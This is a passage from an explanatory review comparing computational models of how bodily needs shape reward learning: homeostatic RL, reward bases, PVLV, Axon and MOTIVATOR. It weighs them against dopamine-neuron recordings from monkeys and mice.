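| Drink, then eat | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.7 | 3 |

Drinking first earns the rat slightly more reward and leaves it less deprived in between. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the rat's starting and final states, so a route that takes it close to death gives as much reward as a direct one.

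The proof assumes that the rat ends at its set point, but no real body stays there for long. The result still holds if the rat's life has no fixed end and its distance from the set point stays within limits, because the extra term then shrinks to 0.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount future rewards at all. But they need discounting only because they define reward as a change in distance. An agent penalised for its distance at every step over a fixed period would look after its body without discounting. Yoshida and colleagues relate this definition of reward to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. The theorem is about the best possible behaviour, so it doesn't show that an animal will learn that behaviour or that its brain calculates D.

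### Preparing for a need

Hull's theory did not easily explain why animals sometimes act before they have a deficit, and even create one. In 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham gave animals ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each day after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in response to the cue.

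Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could respond to a cue for a temperature-lowering drug by producing heat or by doing nothing. The agents learned to produce heat, although this first moved them away from the set point. Suppose the cue comes one step before the drug lowers an animal's temperature by 2 units, and the temperature stays there for a step and then recovers. If reward is the reduction in distance from the set point, doing nothing gives rewards of 0, −2, 0 and 2. Warming up by 1 unit in advance gives −1, 0, 0 and 1, if the extra warmth wears off with the drug. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is −0.34 for doing nothing and −0.27 for warming up, so warming up is better.

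When needs affect each other, it can also be worth letting one get worse temporarily. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which takes the body further from its normal temperature but helps it fight the infection, and so shortens the time it spends in a bad state.

### Taste as an estimate

Since nutrients take time to reach the blood, Keramati and Gutkin calculate the reward from an estimate of the outcome's effect, based on its taste:

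$$r = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat K_t)$$

The body still changes by the true amount K. The reward therefore comes immediately, while satiety depends on what the animal has really absorbed.

They tested this against an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and later pecked more slowly, while the second group never switched. In the simulation, pecking increases as the agent learns what the yellow key does and decreases as it becomes less thirsty. For the second group, the estimate K̂ is 0 because the animals can't taste the water, so the yellow key earns no reward. McFarland also found that animals stopped after the same total amount of water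 whichever way it reached the stomach, which fits the use of the true K for satiety.

The model reproduces the shape of the pecking and ethanol results, but both were published before the model, so it didn't predict them. Setting the estimate to 0 for anything the animal can't taste also seems too strict, because Tan and colleagues' mice learned to prefer glucose through their gut even when they couldn't taste sweetness. Keramati and Gutkin accept that animals can learn what a taste is worth, but this learning requires a signal that arrives after swallowing, and their reward equation doesn't include one. The theorem also requires the estimate to be correct on average, which it isn't for saccharin.

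To explain why animals overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for such food, whatever the animal needs. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy in a mouthful. If K is 1 and T is 4, the animal eats as if its set point were 2 units higher. The model reproduces overeating only because they added this term.

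### One value for each kind of reward

If hunger only makes food more rewarding, cached values stay the same until the animal eats again, so *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* examines how hunger could change behaviour quickly.

Millidge, Walton and Bogacz (2022), in *Reward Bases*, proposed a model that avoids the wait, and Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, developed it into a fuller account. Each kind of reward, such as food or water, has its own value and its own prediction error:

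$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

$$V_i(s) \leftarrow V_i(s) + \alpha\,\delta_i \qquad\qquad V(s) = \sum_i w_i V_i(s)$$

The vector learner in the two-lever example works this way, and because it keeps the food and water values separate, it can adjust at once to a change in need even when half-trained. Suppose it has pressed each lever three times, with α at 0.2. The food errors for the left lever are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which raise its food value to 0.488. The right lever's water value is also 0.488. With weights of 10 for food and 6 for water, the levers are worth 4.88 and 2.93. When a meal reduces the food weight to 0, they are worth 0 and 2.93, so the learner immediately switches to the right lever. An ordinary temporal-difference learner with the same experience would press left three more times before switching, as its value for that lever fell to 3.90, 3.12 and 2.50.

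Millidge and colleagues compared the models in a simulated room of 36 squares containing three objects. Only one object was valuable at a time, and in one set of runs the valuable object changed every 50 episodes. The reward bases agent adapted quickly, while the ordinary agent had to relearn its values after each change. The reward bases agent stored 108 numbers, three for each square. Another flexible method, the successor representation, performed about as well but stored 1,296.

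In a simulation of Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment, the ordinary learning model and the reward bases model both learned to avoid the salt lever in the normal state. When the simulated rat became short of sodium, the ordinary model still predicted avoidance, but the reward bases model predicted approach before the rat had tasted any salt in that state.

A third simulation modelled dopamine responses in rats that had filled up on either food or sucrose. On the first trial after the meal, the lever for the reward they had just filled up on produced a smaller dopamine response, before that lever had delivered anything. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain this, but reward bases can, because the current need scales each prediction error. However, Millidge and colleagues fitted the weights to the dopamine data, so the simulation shows that the model can reproduce the pattern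 but doesn't test whether it can predict the size of the change. Their reanalysis of dopamine neuron recordings from one monkey also gave preliminary support for separate prediction errors.

### Problems for separate values

A stored value also depends on how the animal behaved while learning it. Suppose the two levers are in a side room, and a rat learns about the room while it is hungrier than it is thirsty, so it always presses the food lever. It learns to value the room for food but hardly at all for water. After a meal, it gives the room a value near 0, even though it could get water there. The weighted sum is right only if the rat keeps pressing the food lever. This may partly explain why the simulated agents still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute the need for retraining to imprecise values learned from limited experience.

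The salt simulation has a different weakness. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight could be negative when the body has too much salt and positive when it has too little. If reward is proportional to the amount of salt, a deprived rat should like the strongest solution best, which is the same fault as with a negative κ. A separate value for excessive concentration, as in Smith and Read's model, could fix this, but then the modeller has to decide in advance which kinds of reward to include. In the dopamine simulation, food and sucrose had separate values even though both relieve hunger.

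Homeostatic reinforcement learning can more easily explain why an animal prefers a particular amount. If a rat is 2 units short of sodium, a squirt that provides 1 unit gives a reward of 1, a squirt of 2 gives a reward of 2, and a squirt of 3 gives a reward of only 1, because it leaves the rat 1 unit over its set point. Keramati and Gutkin make the same prediction for food, which could help test their model against models that multiply the amount by need. But their model implies that a rat already at its set point should dislike any extra sodium, whereas Smith says that such rats normally like moderately salty water.

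Balleine's results on incentive learning are also a problem for the basic reward bases model, in which his rats should have adjusted to a new level of hunger at once. Millidge and colleagues refined the model to scale learning by the square of the current need, based partly on evidence that animals learn less about food when full. At half the maximum need, learning is a quarter as fast, and at zero need it stops. This could explain why the rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, because they would have learned little about the lever. But it can't explain why the rats trained while hungry kept pressing when full, or why eating the food away from the lever in the new state helped them adjust.

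### Can the two approaches be combined?

Millidge and colleagues criticise homeostatic models for storing a single overall value, which the animal can correct only by experiencing the reward in its new state. The criticism is fair for the simplest version. But in the version that Keramati and Gutkin used to simulate the pecking experiment, the agent learns what each key delivers and then works out how much that would help at the moment. Such an agent could also pass the salt test if it had learned that the lever led to salt, but it would do so by planning, which the reward bases model was meant to make unnecessary.

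The approaches also differ in how they handle future needs. The reward bases model values tomorrow's water according to today's thirst. Under this model, a rat that has just drunk its fill gives water a weight of 0, so it has no reason to go to a pool before a dry day. A homeostatic learner can learn that going there is worthwhile if it includes its internal state in what it learns about, but this requires much more learning. With ten levels each of hunger and thirst, a room of 36 squares has 3,600 combinations to learn, whereas the reward bases model needs only 72 values.

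Homeostatic theory does offer an answer to the question of where the weights come from. For small outcomes, the reward is approximately a weighted sum, in which each weight is the rate at which that need changes the distance. With straight-line distance,

$$w_i = \frac{h_i^* - h_i}{D}$$

The rat that is short of 3 units of food and 4 of water has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. After it drinks its fill, the food weight rises to 1, although the rat is no hungrier. Using these weights in the reward bases model would let the model adjust its values immediately and make the value of food depend on thirst. The approximation is good for small amounts but less accurate for larger ones. Before the drink, it values the full meal at 1.8, when the true reward is 1. Millidge and colleagues mostly assume that the weights are known, but they suggest setting each in proportion to its own deficit, perhaps in the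 hypothalamus, which would leave out the effect of thirst on the value of food.

*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also starts from Keramati and Gutkin's theory and adds an account of how the brain might use the body's state to adjust values it has already learned. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compares an agent that learns from one combined homeostatic reward with an agent that has a separate module for each drive. The modular agent reached its set points faster and stayed closer to them when conditions changed. This suggests that separate modules can help an artificial learner, but it isn't evidence that animals learn this way. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses a single agent that seeks two resources, to imitate an animal more closely.

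More recent work has extended the idea of a set point beyond the individual body. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) links the homeostatic states of two simulated agents to encourage them to help each other. Keramati and Gutkin had limited their theory to rewards that the body regulates, and regarded social contact and novelty as unsolved cases. Yoshida and colleagues, including Gutkin, are more optimistic. They cite evidence that the hypothalamus regulates social contact much as it regulates food, and a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. The case for money is weaker than the case for social contact, which can draw on identified brain circuits, because a theorist could invent a set point for almost anything a person wants, and the theory would then explain very little.

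## How do PVLV and Axon represent drives?

Keramati and Gutkin's theory and reward bases can each be written in a few lines of algebra, and neither depends much on which brain area does which job. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and his colleagues instead simulate networks in which each part stands for a brain area, then check whether the network learns as an animal would. Their PVLV model has a separate channel for each kind of reward but no drives. Their newer software, Axon, adds drives.

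### Eight channels and one dopamine signal

PVLV (pronounced "Pavlov") is short for "primary value, learned value". *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with two learning systems. One, which represents the ventral striatum, learns to expect primary rewards such as food and cancels the dopamine burst that an expected reward would otherwise cause. The other, which represents the amygdala, learns which cues predict those rewards and triggers a burst when a cue appears. Ordinary temporal-difference learning does both jobs with one equation. Mollick and colleagues separate them partly because real neurons can show one effect without the other. If a reward comes more than about four seconds after its cue, dopamine neurons learn to respond to the cue but go on responding almost as strongly to the reward.

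Earlier versions of PVLV treated reward as a single number throughout. The 2020 version has channels for four rewards and four punishments, and a modeller can add more. The documentation for one version of the code, pkg.go.dev's *pvlv* (2024), names the rewards as water, food, a mate and a spare, and the punishments as shock, nausea, sharp objects and a spare. (The site pkg.go.dev hosts documentation for software written in the Go language.) Each outcome, or US, has its own units almost all the way through the network:

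| Part of the model | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | One for each outcome |
| Basolateral amygdala | Two groups for each outcome |
| Central amygdala, lateral part | Two for each outcome |
| Central amygdala, medial part | One for each outcome |
| Ventral striatum | Four for each outcome, 32 in all |
| Brainstem relay to the dopamine neurons | One for all outcomes |
| Dopamine neurons | Two for all outcomes, of which only one affects learning |

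Most parts have at least two units or groups for each outcome, one to collect evidence that the outcome is coming and one to collect evidence that it isn't. When a cue stops leading to food, the second kind learns to oppose the first, and the original memory largely survives. Each outcome has fixed connections to its own amygdala units, while the connections from cues start out weak and spread over all the channels, and learning strengthens the right ones.

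The model uses the same learning mechanism for rewards and punishments. A dopamine burst strengthens active connections onto cells with D1 dopamine receptors, and a pause strengthens those onto cells with D2 receptors. In a reward channel, the D1 cells learn that the outcome is coming and the D2 cells learn that it isn't. In a punishment channel, they swap roles. The modeller therefore has to decide in advance whether each outcome is good or bad.

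The channels merge just before the dopamine neurons. If A<sub>i</sub> is the amygdala's net evidence for reward i, the brainstem relay adds up the evidence for the four rewards and responds only when the total rises:

$$b_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i A_i(t) - \sum_i A_i(t-1)\Big)$$

A cue that raises the evidence for either water or food from 0 to 0.8 produces a burst of 0.8. If the evidence for water falls from 0.8 to 0 just as the evidence for food rises from 0 to 0.8, the total doesn't change, so there is no burst.

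Bad news takes a different route. The lateral habenula, a small structure that makes dopamine neurons pause, is also a single unit in the model. It combines signals from all eight channels into one number between −1 and 1, so a shock and a missing meal can cause the same pause. Mollick and colleagues call the resulting dopamine signal "effectively scalar". (The second dopamine unit represents a small group of neurons that fire in bursts at unpleasant events, but nothing in the model learns from it.)

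### Separate memories, shared error

PVLV differs from reward bases, in which each kind of reward has its own prediction error. In PVLV, the same error reaches every channel, but only channels that are already active can learn from it. When food arrives, the food units in the amygdala allow the food units in the striatum to learn from the error, while the water units do not learn from it.

This works well as long as outcomes come one at a time. Suppose a rat has learned to expect one unit of food and one of water together, but gets only the food. With separate errors, the food error is 0 and the water error is −1, so only the water expectation falls. With a shared error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the published rule for the striatum would lower both expectations from 1 to 0.8, even though the food arrived as usual. Other parts of the model might correct this later. An experiment might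 distinguish the two kinds of model by leaving out one of two expected rewards and testing whether the animal also expects less of the other.

The separate channels do explain something that a single value can't. Suppose a light already predicts water. The experimenter adds a tone and replaces the water with an equally valuable food. The total reward is exactly what the animal expected, so an ordinary temporal-difference learner has no error and learns nothing about the tone. Real animals do learn about it, an effect called unblocking by identity, and Mollick and colleagues include it among their 12 simulations. Their rule for the amygdala is

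$$\Delta w = \varepsilon\, x_{t-1}\,(1+|\delta|)\,(y^* - y_{t-1})$$

Here w is the strength of the connection from a cue to a unit, ε is the learning rate, x is the cue's activity and δ is the dopamine signal. The last term is the change in the unit's activity when the outcome arrives. The food units' activity goes from 0 to 1, so the connection from the tone to those units grows by ε even if δ is 0.

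According to the paper's text, learning requires at least some dopamine, which is a stricter condition than the equation's. The recommended baseline in the code documentation is likewise close to 0, where the equation has a 1. Mollick and colleagues also cite evidence that unblocking in animals depends on dopamine neurons. If they are right, swapping water for food must itself cause some dopamine response, even though the total value hasn't changed.

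PVLV has no input for hunger or thirst. Its four kinds of input are outcomes, cues, the surroundings and a signal for when each outcome is due. A cue for water therefore causes the same dopamine burst whether or not the simulated animal has just drunk its fill. PVLV stores the same information as the vector learner in the two-lever example, but it lacks that learner's weights.

### Adding a layer for drives

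In 2022 O'Reilly's group began to rewrite PVLV for Axon. The rewrite, in pkg.go.dev's *pvlv* (2022), keeps the division into good and bad outcomes and the units for and against each one. It also gives a larger role to the orbitofrontal cortex, which the 2020 model left out. When the agent gives up on an expected outcome, the amygdala uses the cortex's record of that outcome to select which "against" units learn from the disappointment.

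*boa* (pkg.go.dev, 2023) describes a task with drives, and *choose* (pkg.go.dev, 2025) describes a later version, an arm maze. A layer called Drives holds the current level of hunger, thirst and so on. Each drive has an outcome that satisfies it, and each outcome has at least one cue. The simulated rodent sees a cue at the start of each arm and has to walk down the arm to get the outcome. Arms can differ in length and in how hard they are to climb.

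The task comes from the Rubicon theory. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon* argues that an animal weighs its options cautiously before choosing a goal, then pursues that goal single-mindedly until it succeeds or gives up. Hunger affects this choice by raising the benefit of food, which the animal balances against effort, risk and uncertainty.

Both versions of the task describe the reward in words and give no formula. In the 2023 version, reward is proportional to the outcome's value minus the time and effort spent. In the 2025 version, it depends on the outcome's value in relation to the drive, and effort "modulates" it. A simple way to write the first version is

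$$r = d\,u - c$$

where d is the level of the matching drive, u is the size of the outcome and c is the cost of getting it. This is an illustration and the code may well be more complicated.

### One trial in the maze

Suppose hunger is 0.9 and thirst is 0.1. Food lies at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right arm. Each reward has size 1, and either walk carries a penalty of 0.2. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or consume, and it sees only one cue at a time.

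The agent happens to look at the water cue first. The basolateral amygdala has learned that this cue means water, and it activates its water units regardless of thirst. This change in activity triggers a pulse of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. The pulse gives the basal ganglia (the brain's system for selecting actions, which includes the striatum) a brief chance to commit to a goal. The basal ganglia have a separate group of units for each pairing of an outcome and a drive, and a group can fire only if its drive is active. Thirst is low, so the water group should not fire and the agent should turn away.

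When the food cue comes into view, the amygdala activates its food units, and this time hunger allows the matching group to fire. Whether it fires also depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, which predicts the outcome, and the anterior cingulate cortex, which predicts whether the outcome is worth the effort. If the group fires, the prefrontal cortex holds the goal while the agent walks. At the end of the arm, the agent eats the food and gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A temporary trace has marked the connections that led to its decision at the start of the arm, and if the reward is more than the agent expected, a dopamine burst strengthens them.

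The agent can also commit to a cue that doesn't serve its current drive, a mistake called BadCSGate in the 2025 documentation and WrongCSGate in the 2023 version. This can happen if activity in the two cortical areas triggers the basal ganglia despite the mismatch. If the agent heads for the water expecting 0.7, it gets 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The error is therefore −0.8, which causes a pause in dopamine that makes the same decision less likely next time. If effort instead cut every reward by a fifth, the agent would expect the food's value of 0.72 and get the water's 0.08, so the error would still be negative, at −0.64.

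Axon has two ways to keep a hungry agent away from water. The Drives layer should prevent the mistake, and if it happens anyway, dopamine trains the agent not to repeat it. Only the first resembles the instant change in the salt experiment, and even that may not work for a completely new need. An agent that had never been thirsty could have learned which cue means water, but its group for water and thirst would never have fired, so dopamine could not have trained that group. Thirst would then allow the untrained group to fire, with effects that are hard to predict. The task's documentation doesn't describe a test of this.

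The programmers also help the agent with an "instinct" that turns it until it sees a cue that suits its current drive, then walks it forward and makes it eat. The simulated motor cortex learns from this behaviour and gradually takes over. Success in the maze therefore wouldn't show that the network had learned on its own to look for food when the agent is hungry. The documentation lists statistics for monitoring the network, including how often it commits to the wrong cue, but gives no results.

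Parts of the model are also unfinished. The 2023 version predicts reward with a simpler learning rule instead of the full PVLV system, and doesn't test extinction. The 2025 version uses PVLV, but computes the dopamine signal that trains the basal ganglia only when the agent consumes something. Its to-do list includes fixing a reward that it doesn't discount properly, completing parts of the instinct, and adding a mechanism to stop new cues from distracting an agent that already has a goal. The Rubicon page's section on the amygdala, dopamine and drives is still a placeholder. Newer releases of the software may have addressed some of these gaps.

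### Tastes multiplied by needs

An older model does more with bodily needs. Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock (2007), in *Dopaminergic and Non-Dopaminergic Value Systems in Conditioning and Outcome-Specific Revaluation*, call it MOTIVATOR, for "Matching Objects To Internal VAlues Triggers Option Revaluations". It has no channel for food as such. Instead, cells in its lateral hypothalamus each pair one taste with one need, so that sweetness goes with a shortage of sugar, saltiness with a shortage of salt, savouriness with a shortage of protein and fattiness with a shortage of fat. Each cell multiplies the strength of the taste x<sub>i</sub> by the strength of the need m<sub>i</sub>, and a cell in the amygdala adds up the results for a particular food:

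$$V_{\text{food}} = \sum_i m_i x_i$$

Suppose one food is 0.8 sweet and 0.2 fatty, and another is 0.8 savoury and 0.2 fatty. When every need is 1, both foods are worth 1. A large meal of the sweet food reduces the need for sugar to 0.2 and the need for fat to 0.8:

| Food | Value before the meal | Value after a meal of the sweet food |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| Savoury | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96 |

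Both foods lose value, but the one the animal ate loses far more. The model produces this effect, called sensory-specific satiety, without the separate factor for each food that a single hunger drive would need. Axon's maze, in its simplest form, has one outcome for each drive, so it could produce the effect only if the modeller gave each food its own drive.

A cue's value also changes with the animal's needs. While the animal eats, the sight of a cue becomes linked to the amygdala cell for that food, and that cell becomes linked back to the hypothalamic cells that activated it. When the cue next appears without food, it activates the amygdala cell, which recreates the pattern of tastes in the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus multiplies that pattern by the animal's current needs and returns a new total. The amygdala passes the total to the orbitofrontal cortex, where the cues compete. If the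 animal has just eaten the sweet food, the cue for it loses value without further training.

Dranias and colleagues ran this model on three kinds of task, in which simulated animals received free food, learned that a cue predicted food, or chose between two cues. Variants of these tasks covered devaluation, satiety for a particular food, extinction and reversal. They also compared the activity of 11 types of simulated cell with recordings from real neurons. The model reproduces the finding that monkeys move their eyes faster for a large reward than for a small one, but this comparison is less close than it looks, because the experimenters varied the amount of juice while the modellers varied hunger.

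Animals distinguish more than tastes and nutrients. The thirsty rats that could tell two flavoured drinks apart got the same thing from both, so in this model a change in need like the one a meal produces would devalue both drinks equally. Dranias and colleagues also limit their claim of automatic revaluation to cues. They accept Balleine's evidence that some actions need incentive learning, but their model doesn't explain why cues and actions differ.

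These models make several claims about needs and outcomes, but only some of them have support from simulations:

| Claim | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate expectations for different rewards | PVLV | Simulated, including unblocking by identity |
| Prefrontal cortex holds the expected outcome | PVLV | The modellers supply this signal as an input |
| Agent commits to the cue that suits its drive | Axon | Built into a working task, with no documented results |
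| A meal devalues one food more than others | MOTIVATOR | Simulated |
| A need changes a cue's value without retraining | MOTIVATOR | Simulated for hunger and satiety |
| A need turns a repulsive outcome into an attractive one | PVLV and Axon | No documented simulation |

### Can one outcome be both good and bad?

The last row is close to an objection that Steven Byrnes has raised to PVLV, a model he otherwise admires and has borrowed from. Salivating in anticipation of salt is a good sign if an animal is short of salt and a bad sign if it has just had too much. In PVLV, each channel is permanently good or bad, and its evidence goes from the amygdala towards the dopamine neurons without any adjustment for the state of the body. Byrnes thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem must sit between the two and work out what the evidence currently means. (He also thinks that one dopamine signal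 can't train all the parts of the brain that PVLV asks it to.)

Jessica Mollick said in a reply that in the PVLV model, information about the body can travel from the hypothalamus to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and then to the ventral striatum. The brain may well have such a route, but the 2020 simulations don't include it, because the modellers replaced the prefrontal cortex with an input that signals only which outcome is due and when. Her reply describes what the architecture allows, and nobody can yet check it against a simulation.

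Byrnes suspects that the learning would go wrong even with the route in place, and the published equations give this some support. A modeller could give salt two inputs, a reward channel for sodium and a punishment channel for excessive concentration, much as Smith and Read's model does. If a rat with plenty of sodium then gets a squirt of strong salt solution, both inputs become active, but the punishment is larger, so dopamine pauses. In the striatum's reward channel, the D2 cells learn from a pause that the outcome isn't coming, so the striatum learns not to expect sodium even though the rat has just tasted it.

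The amygdala might escape this problem. According to the 2024 documentation on pkg.go.dev, when an outcome is present, its own signal overrides the sign of the dopamine signal in the amygdala units that the outcome activates. The size of the dopamine signal still affects how fast those units learn. So the amygdala could correctly link the lever with sodium while the striatum learned the wrong association. If a later need for sodium could amplify the amygdala's sodium units, the lever might become attractive at once, but PVLV has no input that would do this.

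Axon's Drives layer supplies part of what is missing. The same water can be worth 0.7 to a thirsty agent and almost nothing to one that has just drunk, and this value is calculated before the dopamine signal, roughly where Byrnes wants it. But in the 2023 version the simulated environment calculates the reward, so the model doesn't explain how a brain would do it. A drive that falls to 0 also makes an outcome worthless rather than repulsive, though the effort of getting it still counts against it. Zhang and colleagues met the same limit when they multiplied by a positive κ. To make salt change from bad to good, Axon would need the same two inputs for salt, and it might then have the same trouble in the striatum.

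Byrnes accepts that MOTIVATOR's hypothalamus is in the right place to make an outcome attractive to a hungry animal and unattractive to a full one, but he doubts that it would respond quickly enough. If a calm animal sees a red light that has always preceded a shock, its hypothalamus should switch to alarm immediately. He worries that MOTIVATOR's matching process would give too much weight to the calm signals still coming from the hypothalamus, though he says he has studied this model less closely and may have misunderstood it.

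Axon's developers could test the model by repeating Robinson and Berridge's experiment in it, with the sodium drive at 0 throughout training. For a fair test, they would also have to switch off the instinct, because the agent would otherwise go to the salt by instinct.

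## Does dopamine carry one error signal or several?

In the PVLV model, all outcomes share one dopamine error, while in the reward bases model each kind of reward has its own. Recordings from dopamine neurons should help to decide between them. Suppose an animal is hungry and thirsty and values a food cue and a water cue equally. If dopamine neurons carry a single error, each neuron should respond about equally to the two cues. If each kind of reward has a separate error, some neurons should respond mainly to the food cue and others mainly to the water cue.

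### A common scale

In *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014) tested whether dopamine neurons respond to what a reward is or to how much a monkey values it. Two monkeys chose between pictures that stood for one of two juices or an even chance of either. Some pictures stood for 0.45 ml and others for a gamble between 0.3 and 0.6 ml. Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant juice, and one also liked to gamble.

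The monkeys chose consistently. In all 20 combinations of three pictures, a monkey that usually preferred picture A to B and B to C also usually preferred A to C. The researchers could therefore give each picture a value, measured as the amount of blackcurrant juice the monkey found equally attractive.

They then recorded from 77 dopamine neurons while showing the pictures one at a time. Pictures that a monkey valued equally produced indistinguishable responses, even when they promised different juices or different risks. Firing rose for pictures that were better than average and fell for those that were worse. This relationship was significant in two-thirds of the neurons. Lak and colleagues reported the same pattern when they compared juice with food.

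An animal can also value the same reward differently at different times. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, had monkeys bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them. Their bids for identical amounts varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* argues that a useful signal should track subjective value in this way, because an animal should maximise what rewards are worth to it rather than their physical size.

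Similar evidence from people concerns the cortex rather than dopamine. In 2011, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher scanned hungry and thirsty people choosing between gambles. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked the value of both money and food on one scale. Part of the hypothalamus mainly tracked the value of food.

A vector learner also has to add up its separate values before it chooses, so a common scale in the cortex isn't evidence against separate values. The dopamine results are more relevant, but most of them compare one juice with another. Both juices relieve thirst, so a brain with separate errors for food and water might well use the same neurons for both juices. Comparing juice with food is a better test, but the data for that comparison come from only 19 neurons in one monkey.

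### Seven neurons out of 19

Millidge and colleagues, a team that included Lak, reanalysed those 19 neurons. The monkey had seen pictures that signalled three amounts of juice and two amounts of banana, and its two favourites were 0.9 ml of juice and 1.5 g of banana. If dopamine carried a single error signal, both favourites should make every neuron fire more, and a neuron that responds strongly to one should respond strongly to the other. The correlation between the neurons' responses to the two favourites was slightly below 0. When the researchers randomly shuffled the trials between the two pictures 1,000 times, the correlation was higher than the real one every time.

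One neuron fired more for larger amounts of juice but fired below its normal rate when the monkey saw the picture that signaled 1.5 g of banana. This makes sense if the neuron signals an error about fluid, because the banana contained less fluid than the average reward in the experiment. Another neuron's firing matched the monkey's preferences across all types of reward. Both neurons were recorded on the same day, so day-to-day changes in the monkey's tastes can't explain the difference.

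To count the selective neurons, Millidge and colleagues fitted an equation to each one:

$$S = b_0 + b_1 R + b_2 I R$$

Here S is the number of spikes soon after the picture appears, R is the value of the reward to the monkey, and I is 1 for juice and −1 for banana. A neuron's sensitivity to value is b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> for juice and b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>2</sub> for banana, so a neuron that signals a single error should have a b<sub>2</sub> of 0. All 19 neurons had a positive b<sub>1</sub>, and in seven of them b<sub>2</sub> differed significantly from 0. About one neuron should pass the significance threshold by chance. In a 2023 preprint, Millidge and colleagues had counted 13 selective neurons using a different equation and a slightly earlier time window, so the number depends quite a lot on the method.

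Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of reward types, and few responded to only one. This is evidence against the simplest version of reward bases, in which each neuron carries the error for one type of reward. But the brain could still recover separate errors from mixtures. Suppose an animal gets food it didn't expect and misses water it did expect, so the food error is 1 and the water error is −1. The total is 0, so a single signal would teach the animal nothing. If one neuron combines the food and water errors in proportions of 80% and 20%, and a second neuron does the reverse, their signals are 0.6 and −0.6. The brain could work out both errors from these two numbers.

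Millidge and colleagues simulated a network in which dopamine neurons carried random mixtures of error signals and connected at random to the striatum. The network still learned the right values for juice and banana, and could weight them by need. This would work in a brain only if different parts of the striatum received different mixtures. That is anatomically possible, because the branches of one dopamine neuron reach on average only 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* also shows with a model that broad, unspecific connections could in principle deliver several errors, but leaves open whether the striatum uses the connections this way.

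Fruit flies come closer to having one kind of dopamine neuron for each kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues cite evidence that different dopamine neurons in flies respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* describes specific groups of these neurons that take part in behaviour driven by hunger or thirst. These findings don't show that mammals are organised in the same way.

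### Different neurons without different drives

Dopamine neurons differ in many ways unrelated to needs. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* lists differences in how they respond to good and bad events, novelty, threats and movement. *Distracting stimuli evoke ventral tegmental area responses in rats* describes an experiment by Engelhard and colleagues in which dopamine neurons' activity during a navigation task reflected what animals sensed, how they moved and other features of the task. Animals also eat and drink with different movements and may take longer over one than the other, so a neuron that responds to licking or timing could be mistaken for one that signals water.

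Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that groups of dopamine neurons together carry information about what was unexpected. An animal could use this information to learn which flavour to expect, whether or not it is hungry, so a signal about which reward arrived isn't necessarily a signal about a need.

In 2024, Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed that different dopamine neurons calculate errors from different features of a situation, because each receives only some of the brain's information about it. Together, these errors still make up one ordinary reward prediction error, which trains a single value. Suppose the picture for juice is red, the picture for banana is blue, and each is worth 10. A neuron that receives information about red things responds to the juice picture, and one that receives information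 about blue things responds to the banana picture, so they look like neurons for drink and food. But if the monkey then drinks its fill, the first neuron keeps responding to red until the monkey learns that red pictures are now worth less. In the reward bases model, its response would fall at once.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports some support for this idea. The dopamine neurons that supply the dorsomedial striatum, which receives input from the visual cortex, responded to visual features. But the paper notes that these responses could instead come from the superior colliculus, another visual area.

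Millidge and colleagues checked whether the neurons simply preferred particular pictures. A model with a separate firing rate for each of the five pictures described the data less efficiently than one based on value and type of reward, which makes such a preference less likely. But the monkey wanted both food and drink throughout, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the neurons' responses depended on its needs.

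### Water that arrives ten minutes later

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a clearer division between food and water, but in signals that last for minutes. They gave thirsty mice water for five minutes while recording individual dopamine neurons. About 22% of the neurons became active as the mice licked, and 39% became active about ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone. Water pumped into the stomach also caused a delayed response, but salt water strong enough to dehydrate the mice did not. The neurons seem to respond as water reaches the blood.

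Liquid food in the stomach activated 10% of the neurons during the infusion and 13% afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food.

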